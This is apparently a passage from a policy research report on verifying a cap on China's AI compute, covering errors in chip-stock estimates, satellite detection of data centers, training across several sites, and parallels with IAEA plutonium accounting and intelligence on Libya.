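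| | Known stock exact | Known stock uncertain, independent errors | Known stock uncertain, errors in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of exceeding 2 million | 36% | 39% | 40% |
| Chance of exceeding 2.5 million | 10% | 12% | 16% |
| Chance of exceeding 3 million | 3% | 3% | 6% |
| Lowest cap certifiable with 95% confidence | 2.8 million | 2.85 million | 3.1 million |

To certify compliance with 95% confidence, the verifier therefore needs a cap at least 1.5 to 1.7 times its best estimate, so China would have to appear to use no more than about two thirds of its allowance. For 99% confidence, the cap would have to be 3.5 to 4 million, roughly double the best estimate. The top of ChinaTalk's interval for total compute, which includes rented compute, is similarly 1.7 times its median.

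The same evidence could prove a breach with 95% confidence only if the cap were below about 1.5 million, even if the known stock is treated as exact. If the cap were between 1.5 million and 2.8 million, the evidence could establish neither compliance nor a breach.

Smuggling causes most of the uncertainty. A 25% uncertainty in the known stock adds only 50,000 to the bound if the errors are independent. Measuring the detection rate could therefore tighten the bound a great deal, while better records of legal sales would hardly help. In the earlier example of tracing 100 smuggled chips to their first buyers, the top of the range for smuggling was 760,000, assuming the count of known smuggled chips is right. Adding that to 1.2 million gives 1.96 million, just below a cap of 2 million. Huawei's output would then be the larger source of error.

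### Errors that go in the same direction

For two uncertain quantities, the variance of the sum is

σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With ρ = 0 some of the errors cancel, and with ρ = 1 none do.

Like its smuggling estimate, ChinaTalk's interval for the total runs almost exactly from the sum of the channels' low figures to the sum of their high ones, which amounts to assuming that the channels' errors are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1). Treating the errors as independent would narrow the range to roughly 2.1 million to 4 million H100e, lowering the top by 800,000 without any new evidence about chips.

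The errors in these estimates are probably somewhat positively correlated. If the assumed 8-bit rating of Huawei's 910C is too low, every 910C in the total is undercounted. Traders who are good at hiding servers may also be good at hiding memory, so smuggled chips and Huawei's output could both be higher than estimated. This would be more likely if a government organized the cheating.

Other errors offset one another. If Chinese firms can buy more Huawei chips than outsiders think, they might buy fewer smuggled ones. Epoch AI points out that in its ownership data, a larger share for one company leaves fewer Nvidia chips for the others if the total is fixed. Analysts could use such limits to rule out some combinations of estimates, but they would need to model the channels together.

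Dividing an estimate into more parts can make it look more precise without adding information. Suppose an analyst estimates a total of 1 million, give or take 50%. If the analyst splits it into ten equal parts, each still uncertain by 50%, and treats their errors as independent, the uncertainty in the total falls to 16%. Epoch AI ran into this problem when it divided 2025 into the periods before, during and after the ban on H20 sales. It added a random factor shared by all three periods to keep the range for the year from becoming too narrow.

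### Channels that nobody counted

A 90% interval covers uncertainty only in the quantities that the analyst included, not in sources of chips that the analyst left out. Epoch AI's ownership explorer left out smuggled chips until April 30, 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Adding the median estimate of smuggled chips alone raised the Chinese total by about 60%, from just over 5% of the world's compute to nearly 9%. Anyone who had used the earlier interval as an upper bound on all the chips in China would have missed the smuggled ones, although Epoch AI had not made a mistake.

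The smaller Chinese chipmakers are a less obvious omission. Huawei was originally the only Chinese designer in Epoch AI's sales data. By ChinaTalk's count, the other Chinese firms have sold about 204,000 H100e, equal to nearly a fifth of Epoch AI's recorded stock for China. Epoch AI's *Methodology* now includes Cambricon, which accounts for about 44,000 of those H100e. ChinaTalk also leaves out Tsingmicro and Sunrise, which have each shipped at least 10,000 chips, because it could not find their specifications.

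A verifier can allow explicitly for missing channels, but even a small allowance can prevent it from certifying compliance with 95% confidence. In the worked example, which treated the known stock as exact, the chance of exceeding a cap of 3 million was 3%. If there is also a 5% chance that the model has missed a source large enough to break the cap, the chance of a breach rises to about 8%, which is too high to certify. Better estimates for the known channels could not bring that total below 5%. The verifier would need separate evidence that no large source was missing, or a cap high enough to accommodate one.

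### Old errors and new chips

A stock estimate carries past mistakes forward. If analysts missed a server in 2024 and it still works in 2026, their 2026 total omits it too.

Rapid growth in a country's stock of chips makes errors in earlier estimates less important. Epoch AI found that the compute sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a country's stock grew at that rate, today's chips would make up 40% of it after one year and 16% after two. The gap between the best estimate of 1.86 million and the upper bound of 2.8 million, now about half the best estimate, would shrink to a fifth of the total after one year and less than a tenth after two. But a cap on total stock would stop this growth, so the errors would remain just as important until the chips wore out.

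If an agreement limited how much compute a state may add each year, the verifier could concentrate on current production and shipments and would not need to know how many chips smugglers had brought in before the agreement. A state could still build up a hidden stock before the start date, and the limit would not reveal it.

Estimates of smuggling in a single year are at least as uncertain, in percentage terms, as estimates over several years. Epoch AI's median for 2025 is 480,000 H100e and its upper figure is 1.29 million, or 2.7 times the median. For 2024 and 2025 together, the upper figure is 2.4 times the median. Small yearly errors also add up. A verifier that missed 100,000 H100e every year would undercount the total by 500,000 after five years. If its errors were equally large but random in direction, the typical error after five years would be about 220,000.

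Watching additions lets a verifier check a state's declarations soon after the state makes them. The Digital China Summit (2026) gives an official total of 2,185 exaflops for the first half of 2026. That is 595 exaflops more than at the end of 2025, an increase equivalent to about 600,000 H100e. Half of Huawei's expected output for 2026 would be 440,000 H100e. Smaller Chinese chipmakers and smuggling could plausibly account for the other 160,000, but so could a change in what officials count. Under an agreement, the verifier could ask who had made the new chips and which data centers had received them.

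That task will get larger if China carries out its plans. *China plans to quadruple computing power for AI* reports that the industry ministry aims to reach 9,800 exaflops by 2030. To get there from the mid-2026 total, China would have to add an average of about 1.7 million H100e a year, nearly as much as the best estimate of its entire stock at the end of 2025. A 25% error in one year's additions would then be more than 400,000 H100e.

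## Satellite images and power use: finding clusters instead of counting chips

An error of 400,000 H100e in China's total would be about five times the compute at Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) ranks that campus among the largest AI data centers in the country. Someone adding up chip sales could miss five such campuses, but each would be a group of large buildings with cooling towers on the roofs, visible in satellite images that anyone can buy.

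The aim of counting is to establish how many chips exist, and that of cluster detection is to find where many of them run together. Either can work when the other fails. China's purchase records, even if complete, would not show which building the chips went to. Cluster detection would miss the 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong even if it found every large data center in China, because stored chips give off no heat.

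### What the images show

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a building full of AI chips needs a lot of cooling. Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans, rows of backup diesel generators, and an electrical substation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. The features vary by country. American substations usually stand in the open, while Chinese ones are often inside a plain rectangular building with cables coming out.

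Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels 10 metres wide, which is sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs. A building for 10,000 H100e needs only about 2,000 square metres, or 20 pixels. Analysts need pixels of 50 centimetres or less to recognize generators and substations, and about 30 centimetres to count the fans on a cooling unit. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at the lowest price, photographing all of China once would cost more than $140 million.

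Private analysts usually start with a news report, permit or company statement, then buy images of the site. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite photographs good for following construction but poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. A government with its own satellites can get pictures more easily, but a person or program still has to search them.

Tracking construction helps check declarations. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. A photograph from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations. Construction also takes long enough to give some warning. At Horinger, about 20 months passed between the start of land clearing and the first sign of a working AI building. A state that put chips into an existing building would give much less notice.

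### From fans to chips

To estimate a site's computing power, Epoch AI first identifies the type of cooling equipment and counts the units. It estimates the capacity of each unit from its size and the number and diameter of its fans, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. It then makes two calculations:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

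number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server and network overhead)

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. For many servers, Epoch AI assumes that the rest of the hardware multiplies the power needed per chip by 1.74. If a chip draws 1.2 kilowatts, the total per chip is about 2.1 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts (MW) of IT power can support about 48,000 chips.

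The cooling model can be very accurate. At a Google data center in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated their capacity at 210.5 MW. The water flow stated in a permit implies almost exactly the same capacity. At sites where Epoch AI had another estimate of power to compare against, the model's figure was between 77% and 118% of that estimate. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using those same sites, so the comparison probably overstates its accuracy. An estimate based on product specifications alone could be off by a factor of two.

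Epoch AI's further analysis suggests that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the errors are lognormal, a 90% interval would run from about 0.65 to 1.54 times the estimate. That is about as wide, in percentage terms, as Epoch AI's usual interval for chip sales, but it applies to only one site, so the absolute error is smaller. A 50% error for an 80,000-H100e campus is 40,000 H100e, while the same percentage error for a country's stock can be a million.

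Mistaking one type of cooling for another causes larger errors. Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, which can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, because they have no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips draw more power. Chinese builders are also trying new designs. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes a campus in Ulanqab, planned for up to 800 MW, that has no central chillers.

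In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is hard to tell from them how many chips there are, what type they are or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that nobody can see the chips, but thinks broad estimates of a site's capacity are still possible. Epoch AI's estimates for xAI's Colossus site in Memphis ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, and the published figure was 300 MW.

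### Huawei's campus at Horinger

The Horinger campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Cottier and Bye bought high-resolution images and found that buildings in the North zone had few or no cooling towers. They concluded that these buildings probably didn't contain powerful AI chips, since modern AI servers can use more than ten times as much power as average servers in the same space. That left four buildings with dense cooling equipment, and the model's estimate of their combined IT power was 286 MW.

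They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, some fans had colored "ghosts", which indicate moving blades. By August 2026, three of the four buildings appeared to be operating. A local government notice in September implied that the fourth was complete but not yet operating.

The images did not show which chips were inside. Cottier and Bye inferred the type from Epoch AI's estimates of what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

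The estimate also depends on how full the buildings are. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* multiplies their capacity by about 76%, the reported share of server racks in use across the wider Horinger development zone. This lowers the figure for the four buildings from 286 MW to 216 MW, and for the three in operation to 170 MW. If those three were full, they would hold about 107,000 H100e. Satellites can photograph the cooling towers, but the occupancy rate comes from China, and under a treaty the state would have a reason to understate it.

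The type of chip matters even more. Horinger gets about 480 H100e from each megawatt of IT power. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center by compute, gets nearly 1,200, based on Epoch AI's figures of 1.1 million H100e and 946 MW. If the chips in Huawei's three buildings were as efficient as those in Colossus 2, the same 170 MW would support 200,000 H100e, or about 260,000 with full racks. There is no sign of such chips at Horinger, and Huawei's documents describe servers built around its own chips. But a verifier who wanted an upper bound from photographs alone would have to use the 260,000 figure, which is more than three times the best estimate.

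### How much of the world's compute analysts have located

Epoch AI, a small organization working from public sources, launched its public database of large AI data centers in November 2025 with just over a dozen sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite its coverage as about 15% of the world's AI compute. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated the share at 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The database now has 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power.

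That percentage depends on Epoch AI's estimate of all chips sold. If the estimate is too low, coverage will look better than it is, so the percentage cannot rule out uncounted chips. Most of the sites are in the United States, where local governments publish building and air-quality permits. Epoch AI also prioritizes large sites and warns that the many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute.

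Coverage of China appears to be much thinner. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-center hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger: Huawei's campus in Wuhu and the company VNET's campus in Ulanqab. If each has about as much compute as Horinger, the three together have around 250,000 H100e. That is roughly an eighth of the best estimate for all the chips in China at the end of 2025, 1.86 million H100e, and the stock has grown since. Most of China's chips must therefore be in smaller data centers, in storage, or at large sites that the search missed.

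There may be at least one such site. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* cites a Bloomberg report that the AI developer Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt data center and switched on part of it. At Horinger's ratio, a gigawatt of IT power would support about 480,000 H100e, six times Horinger's total. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed source, and the part in use may be small. But if a site of that size is complete, an open search for China's largest data centers should have found the buildings.

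### Searching for sites that nobody has announced

To find a secret data center, analysts have to search large areas without a tip. Joshua Clymer tested whether a classifier could help by recognizing data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every facility in the sample with a power capacity above 10 MW but missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

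Four misses are too few to show that small sites are undetectable. A classifier that finds half of all such sites would miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The perfect score above 10 MW is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten give no sample size. If the classifier was tested on 10 large sites and found them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. That limit would fall to about 10% with 30 sites and 1% with 300.

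They don't give a false-positive rate either, meaning the share of other buildings that the classifier wrongly labels as data centers. That rate decides whether the tool is practical. Suppose a verifier searches 50,000 large buildings, of which 10 are secret AI data centers, and the classifier finds all 10:

| False-positive rate | Wrongly flagged buildings | Chance that a flagged building is a secret site |
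|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,500 | 1 in 251 |
| 1% | 500 | 1 in 51 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 1 in 6 |

A classifier that correctly classifies 99% of ordinary buildings would still produce 50 false alarms for every real discovery. Analysts could dismiss many of them with better images, but probably not all. A verifier with a quota like the three or seven inspections a year discussed in the 1963 test-ban talks could not inspect even the 50 false alarms in the last row.

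Many of the correct detections would be irrelevant too, because most data centers are legal and many contain no AI chips. Tan and colleagues cite a local report of 22 data-center projects under construction in one zone of Ulanqab. A verifier who photographed that zone would easily find data centers but would struggle to tell whether one of the halls held chips that the state had not declared.

SatVu offers thermal images at 3.5-meter resolution, day or night, that can show whether equipment is running, according to DataCentreNews UK. It plans to sell the same service for monitoring steel and cement plants, so heat alone does not identify a data center. Electricity records can be more specific, because a data center draws nearly the same power all day, unlike most commercial buildings. But cryptocurrency mines and refrigerated buildings also have steady loads. The US Energy Information Administration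 has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts.

Utilities hold those records, so in China the verifier would need help from the state it was checking. Aerial surveys have a similar limitation. A 2025 survey photographed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, more than twice the number the company had permission to install, but Beijing would be unlikely to allow such a flight over a suspected secret site.

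### What a smaller site looks like

Koopmanschap and Barten explain why detection gets harder somewhere around 10 MW. Assuming about one kilowatt per H100e, they compare three sizes of site:

| Compute | Power | Visible cooling equipment | How common it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers are on only 3% of US commercial buildings under 18,500 m² |
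| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Also found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units beside a 12-metre container | Similar units are on 43% of US commercial buildings |

They conclude that analysts can still find most sites of 10,000 H100e if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection gets worse quickly below that size. If the owner is hiding sites, they think analysts cannot rule out ones of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100e, although a site at the upper end would be hard to conceal. The 10,000 figure comes only from Clymer's test. They point out that one study can show that detection is possible at that size but not that smaller sites are undetectable, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. They also acknowledge that they have not investigated concealment in much depth, so the range for hidden sites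 is a judgment.

How much compute 10 MW can run also depends on the chips. It would be about 4,800 H100e at Horinger's efficiency and nearly 12,000 with chips like those in Colossus 2. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e would need about 210 MW with Huawei's chips but only 85 MW with the more efficient ones. Export controls therefore make large Chinese clusters easier to find by keeping China on chips that need more power for the same compute. Smuggled Nvidia chips are harder to count, and their efficiency also makes them easier to hide once they are running.

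This advantage for the verifier will shrink as chips improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that chips' computing power per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. If that continued, a 10 MW site could hold about four times as much compute after three years while looking the same from above.

### Chips or data centers

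Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than data centers. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think a state that already had the chips could probably hide such a site. The state might then use several of these sites together on one model.

Scher and Thiergart also object that data centers are the wrong thing to regulate. When they wrote, AI accounted for less than a fifth of data-center electricity, so inspectors who visited every large site would mostly find ordinary servers, including some that run classified government networks. At the sites with AI chips, inspectors would still have to count the chips. Scher and Thiergart think it would be simpler to track the chips from the start, since fewer than 20 fabs make them.

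The monitoring Scher and Thiergart have in mind is much more intrusive than procurement intelligence. Inspectors would record the chips at a factory or declared data center and then watch them with cameras, or the chips would transmit their own locations. An intelligence agency estimating a rival's purchases has no such access. It gets an uncertain total and knows where few of the chips are. The argument about fabs is also weaker for China, where outsiders can identify the main factories but cannot tell how many AI chips they produce. Scher and Thiergart themselves recommend monitoring both chips and data-center construction.

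The main counterargument is that small sites may not matter. Companies with the most compute tend to have the most capable models, and Scher and Thiergart accept that an agreement concerned only with the best current models might need to watch only the largest owners of compute. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e would have about 9% of the compute in Colossus 2. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), which describes a proposed agreement between the United States and China, argues that most chips are in giant data centers that are hard to hide, and that investigators could trace most of the rest through customer records.

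That reply is weaker under a cap, because the leading companies would stop growing and a small secret project would have time to catch up. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 H100s to train today would take about 11,000 in two years, close to the smallest site that satellites can reliably find. *Introducing Plan A* likewise expects verification to fail once academic hardware is enough to train a dangerous model, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

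The claim that most chips are in giant data centers is also hard to confirm. The 96 sites Epoch AI has identified hold about 46% of the world's AI compute, and some are under 50 MW. The share in very large sites could be higher, since Epoch AI has not found them all. China's three largest known sites hold much less than half of the country's AI compute.

### Training a model across several sites

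If several data centers can train one model together, limiting the size of each one does not limit the size of the training run. Companies already do this by linking large sites with fast private networks. Scher and Thiergart note that Google trained its Gemini models across multiple data centers by 2024. Epoch AI treats buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data center, whether or not they are networked, so its list of sites doesn't correspond exactly to clusters.

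China has been building long-distance networks that could serve this purpose. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* reports that a network connecting 40 cities opened in December 2025, with a claimed 98% of the efficiency of a single data center. Introl is a data-center contractor repeating a promotional figure, so its report is weak evidence that anyone has trained a leading model that way. Chinese developers don't need efficiency that high, though. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a state that spreads 100,000 H100s over 20 sites and pays 30% more for the training run, an increase they think a government that wanted to cheat could easily afford.

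Training over many small sites with ordinary internet connections is less proven. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, reviewed published experiments and used a simulator to extrapolate their results to sizes that nobody has tried. The findings convinced MIRI that such training was a gap in its proposed treaty, and it tightened the treaty's definition of a cluster. MIRI still expects that other countries would discover such an operation, because the organizers would have to obtain chips that other governments were tracking, and the technicians who set up and maintained a very large number of sites would all have to keep the secret.

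The current evidence therefore favors Scher and Thiergart on sites of moderate size. A well-connected group of data centers can work as one, and a state could build private links between them. The objection that scattered training is impractical applies better to thousands of tiny sites, though a state would probably fail to keep that many sites secret before it reached the technical limits.

The 20-site example is particularly difficult for a verifier relying on satellites. If the verifier has a 10% chance of finding any one site, and those chances are independent, it has an 88% chance of finding at least one. But if the state uses the same disguise everywhere and the disguise works, the chance is much closer to 10%. Even a successful search might reveal only 5,000 of the 100,000 chips, and the verifier would have to trace the network connections or the suppliers to find the rest. Counting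 chips would not reveal the cluster either, since 100,000 H100e is only about a tenth of the gap between the best estimate of China's stock and the upper bound that the public evidence supports.

### Checking one method against the other

A chip total and a list of sites are more useful together, because each limits the errors in the other:

hidden compute ≤ upper bound on total − compute confirmed at known sites

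total compute ≥ sum of the lowest credible figures for the observed sites

Suppose inspectors had confirmed 1.7 million H100e at declared sites in China at the end of 2025. The 95% upper bound on the total was 2.8 million, so up to 1.1 million could be somewhere else. If satellites could rule out any hidden site above 100,000 H100e, the state would need at least 11 hidden sites to run all 1.1 million. Most of the uncertainty in the total comes from smuggled Nvidia chips, and 1.1 million H100e of those would need roughly a gigawatt of power. Hiding that many sites and that much power would be much harder than hiding one building, though the state could avoid the problem by leaving the chips in storage.

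A better count would also leave less compute for satellites to find. Tracing a random sample of smuggled chips might lower the bound to 1.96 million H100e. At most 260,000 H100e would then be missing, which three hidden sites could hold. So few sites would be easier for the state to hide, but they would contain far less compute.

A chip count alone does little to limit how large the largest single cluster could be. Koopmanschap and Barten subtract the chips that analysts can trace to an owner and estimate that about a million are unaccounted for worldwide, which they treat as a rough bound on the largest hidden cluster. A cluster with that many chips would be almost as large as Colossus 2, which needs 946 MW. Satellite images already set a tighter limit, because a site of that size would be extremely hard to miss.

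The compute at observed sites gives a minimum for the total. For Amazon's Trainium2 chips, this minimum was close to the estimate Epoch AI later adopted, but for China it is too low to be very useful. If the uncertainty at the other two large sites is similar to that at Horinger, adding the low ends of the ranges for all three gives only about 110,000 H100e.

Even so, a few sites can raise doubts about an official figure, such as the US estimate that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascends in 2025. Horinger now appears to have about 113,000. If Wuhu has as many, the two campuses would hold more than that annual limit, and Huawei has many other customers. This would not disprove the estimate, because some of the chips date from other years, but it would be a good reason to ask what the estimate covered.

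Cottier and Bye used sales data to check their estimate of the number of chips at Horinger. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have used just over a tenth of them, which is plausible for one of Huawei's largest sites. If the cooling towers had implied more chips than Huawei had ever sold, at least one of the estimates would have been wrong. The check covers only the number of chips, because Cottier and Bye used the same sales data to decide which chips were in the buildings. If Huawei had filled the buildings with something else, the two estimates could still agree.

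## What nuclear material accounting and supply-network intelligence achieved

Nobody outside China can check today's estimates of its compute against the true total. In a few nuclear cases, inspectors eventually went in and counted, which showed how far off the outside estimates had been. Inspectors have also spent decades counting with access to nuclear facilities, and their results give some idea of the best accuracy a verifier could hope for.

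### Accounting for plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, checks that states without nuclear weapons are not turning civilian nuclear material into bombs. Plant operators keep books on their material and, usually once a year, measure what they actually have. The gap between the two is called material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − measured closing stock

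Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, adds 7,500 kg and ships 7,600 kg. It should have 400 kg left. If the operator finds only 380 kg, 20 kg is unaccounted for. A state's stock of chips can be estimated the same way, by adding acquisitions to the opening stock and subtracting removals. But outsiders never get to count the chips, so they have no measured closing stock to compare with the estimate.

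The IAEA wants to know if a state removes a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount from which it might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA's 2001 glossary sets a goal of detecting the removal of separated plutonium within one month, because a state could turn it into bomb parts within weeks. The goal is three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors plan their sampling to give a 90% chance of detection where they want high assurance and 20% where they accept less, usually with a false-alarm rate of 5% or lower.

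These targets are hardest to meet at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used fuel and extracts the plutonium. The material flows through pipes and tanks as a liquid, some of it sticks to the equipment, and nobody can count it piece by piece. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, revisits a calculation that Marvin Miller of MIT published in 1990 for a plant the size of Japan's Rokkasho, which is designed to process 800 tonnes of fuel a year. The smallest loss that accounting alone can reliably detect is

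E = 3.29 × δ × A

where δ is the relative measurement error (one standard deviation) and A is the amount of plutonium that passes through the plant between inventories. The 3.29 is twice 1.645. One 1.645 keeps false alarms down to 5%, and the other gives a 95% chance of detecting a real loss. With an error of 1% and nearly 7,500 kg of plutonium a year, E is 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities.

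If the errors are normally distributed, the alarm threshold is about 123 kg and the chances of an alarm are as follows:

| Plutonium removed in a year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 40 kg | 5 | 13% |
| 123 kg | 15 | 50% |
| 246 kg | 31 | 95% |

A state that took enough for one bomb would be barely more likely to set off the alarm than a state that took nothing.

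*Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) found that the IAEA was using the same 1% figure in 2001 as in 1990, and the agency's 2022 glossary still gives it. The 246 kg figure is still a projection because the Rokkasho plant is unfinished. *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (nuclear-news, 2026) reports that Japan has repeatedly postponed the plant's completion.

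Measuring weekly reduces the material that passes through between measurements to about 144 kg and lowers E to less than 5 kg. But a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so operators would have to estimate much of the material with instruments while the plant kept running. A thief could also take a little each week, so E for the whole year still matters. It would fall to about 34 kg if the weekly errors were independent. But if an instrument read 1% too high every week, the errors would never cancel and E would still be 246 kg. Estimates of how many chips a country has share this weakness when the errors in different channels are in the same direction.

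### What inspectors add

Inspectors therefore look for signs of theft that don't depend on the material balance. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes how this works at two Japanese plants. At Tokai, the older and smaller plant, an IAEA inspector is on duty during each of three shifts whenever the plant is running. For Rokkasho, the IAEA planned cameras and seals, its own on-site laboratory, and instruments that track the solution from tank to tank.

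Inspectors also checked the building itself. Before the operator permanently closed the radioactive cells, inspectors traced critical pipes and took part in calibrating nearly 100 tanks. A laser scanner recorded the layout so that they could look for later changes. During testing, they learned that trapped air was distorting the pressure readings in the tank where the plant makes its most important plutonium measurement, and the operator had to cut away part of the structure.

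This work took years and still had gaps. Johnson and Ehinger (2010), in *Designing and Operating for Safeguards*, say that inspectors could not verify every relevant feature, so they checked the less important ones by random sampling. Kuperman and colleagues point out that a reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves and pumps for cameras and seals to cover. None of these measures reduces the 1% error in the books much, but they give inspectors other reasons to believe that the true loss is far smaller than that error could hide.

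Several real discrepancies show how long doubts can last. In January 2003 the Japanese government reported that Tokai had yielded 206 kg less plutonium than expected since 1977, about 25 significant quantities. Within months it cut the figure to 59 kg, and according to Lyman it attributed the difference to waste, fuel casings and radioactive decay. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) puts the plant's total output at 6.9 tonnes, so the remaining gap was just under 1%. A gap of that size is about what the standard error would predict, but it is enough plutonium for seven bombs. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the IAEA was confident nobody had diverted any of it. Lyman doubted that anyone could know the revised figures so precisely.

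At a nearby fuel factory, 69 kg of material was unaccounted for by 1994, apparently because powder had stuck inside the equipment. Instruments could measure the powder only to within about 15%, an uncertainty of more than one significant quantity. The operator refused to cut the equipment open until a campaign group made the dispute public. It then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and by November 1996 the unaccounted amount was below 10 kg. The IAEA's goal was to detect any diversion of this kind of material within one month.

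Accounting worked better at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant where solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium leaked. The accounting staff were the first to notice the discrepancy, while several safety indicators were malfunctioning. But by then the leak had lasted about eight months, even though the plant's operator had advertised near-real-time accounting.

There is no evidence that anyone stole plutonium in any of these cases, so they are better evidence about false alarms than about how often inspectors would miss a real diversion.

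### What intelligence found out about Libya

Intelligence on the nuclear black market is a closer parallel to counting a rival's chips, because intelligence agencies had no access to the buyer's sites. The best-documented case is Libya's trade with A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist whose network sold uranium-enrichment equipment and weapon designs. In December 2003 Libya renounced its programs and agreed to admit inspectors. A US presidential commission, known as the WMD Commission, then compared earlier American estimates with what Libya declared and inspectors found. The commission's *Case Study* calls the work largely an intelligence success.

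American agencies had penetrated Khan's network. By 2000 they had learned that it was shipping centrifuge technology to Libya, and they later discovered that it had supplied a weapon design. They also detected a shipment of centrifuge technology aboard the BBC China in time for it to be seized. Inspections largely confirmed their picture of Libya's equipment, including its supply of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. The published report omits the number of centrifuges the agencies expected and the number that inspectors found, and it leaves some surprises to a classified version. It is therefore good evidence that agencies can identify what a state is buying, but little evidence of how accurately they can count it.

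The report does give numbers for chemical weapons, and those estimates were much less accurate:

| Subject | Estimate before Libya opened up | What Libya declared or inspections showed |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest date for a nuclear warhead | 2007 | Unrealistically early |
| Mustard agent | At most about 100 tonnes produced | About 24 tonnes held |
| Aerial bombs for chemical weapons | About 1,000 of the 250-kg type | More than 3,500 unfilled munitions, including 250-kg bombs |

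The same agencies overestimated Libya's mustard agent about fourfold and may have underestimated its bombs by a factor of more than three. The comparisons are inexact because Libya could have used or lost some of the agent it made, and because the declared munitions include other types. They also depend on Libya's honesty, and the commission found that Libya was less forthcoming about its chemical and biological work than about its nuclear work.

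The mustard estimate was correct as an upper bound. Analysts had based it on Libya's production capacity and access to the ingredients, and such calculations tend to come out high. Similarly, assuming that SMIC uses all its advanced capacity for AI chips gives a bound eight times Huawei's likely output. The bomb estimate was too low to serve as an upper bound, and nothing in the published report suggests that analysts knew which of the two estimates to trust.

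The warhead date, by contrast, was wrong because analysts gave too much weight to Libya's purchases. In 1999 they had judged that Libya could have a weapon by 2015. After learning of the purchases, they moved the date to 2007, assuming that Libya would get foreign help. Libya had many of the parts but was struggling to make them work. The commission calls it a fundamental error to equate buying with being able to build, and thinks analysts were prone to it partly because so much of the intelligence they received was about purchases.

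A state that buys a working AI server needs only electricity, cooling and competent technicians to run it, so its purchases are a fair guide to its compute. Purchases of chipmaking equipment, like Libya's purchases of centrifuge parts, are a weaker guide to what a state can produce. CXMT, for example, can own plenty of machines and still get a usable yield of only 20% to 30% on its newest memory.

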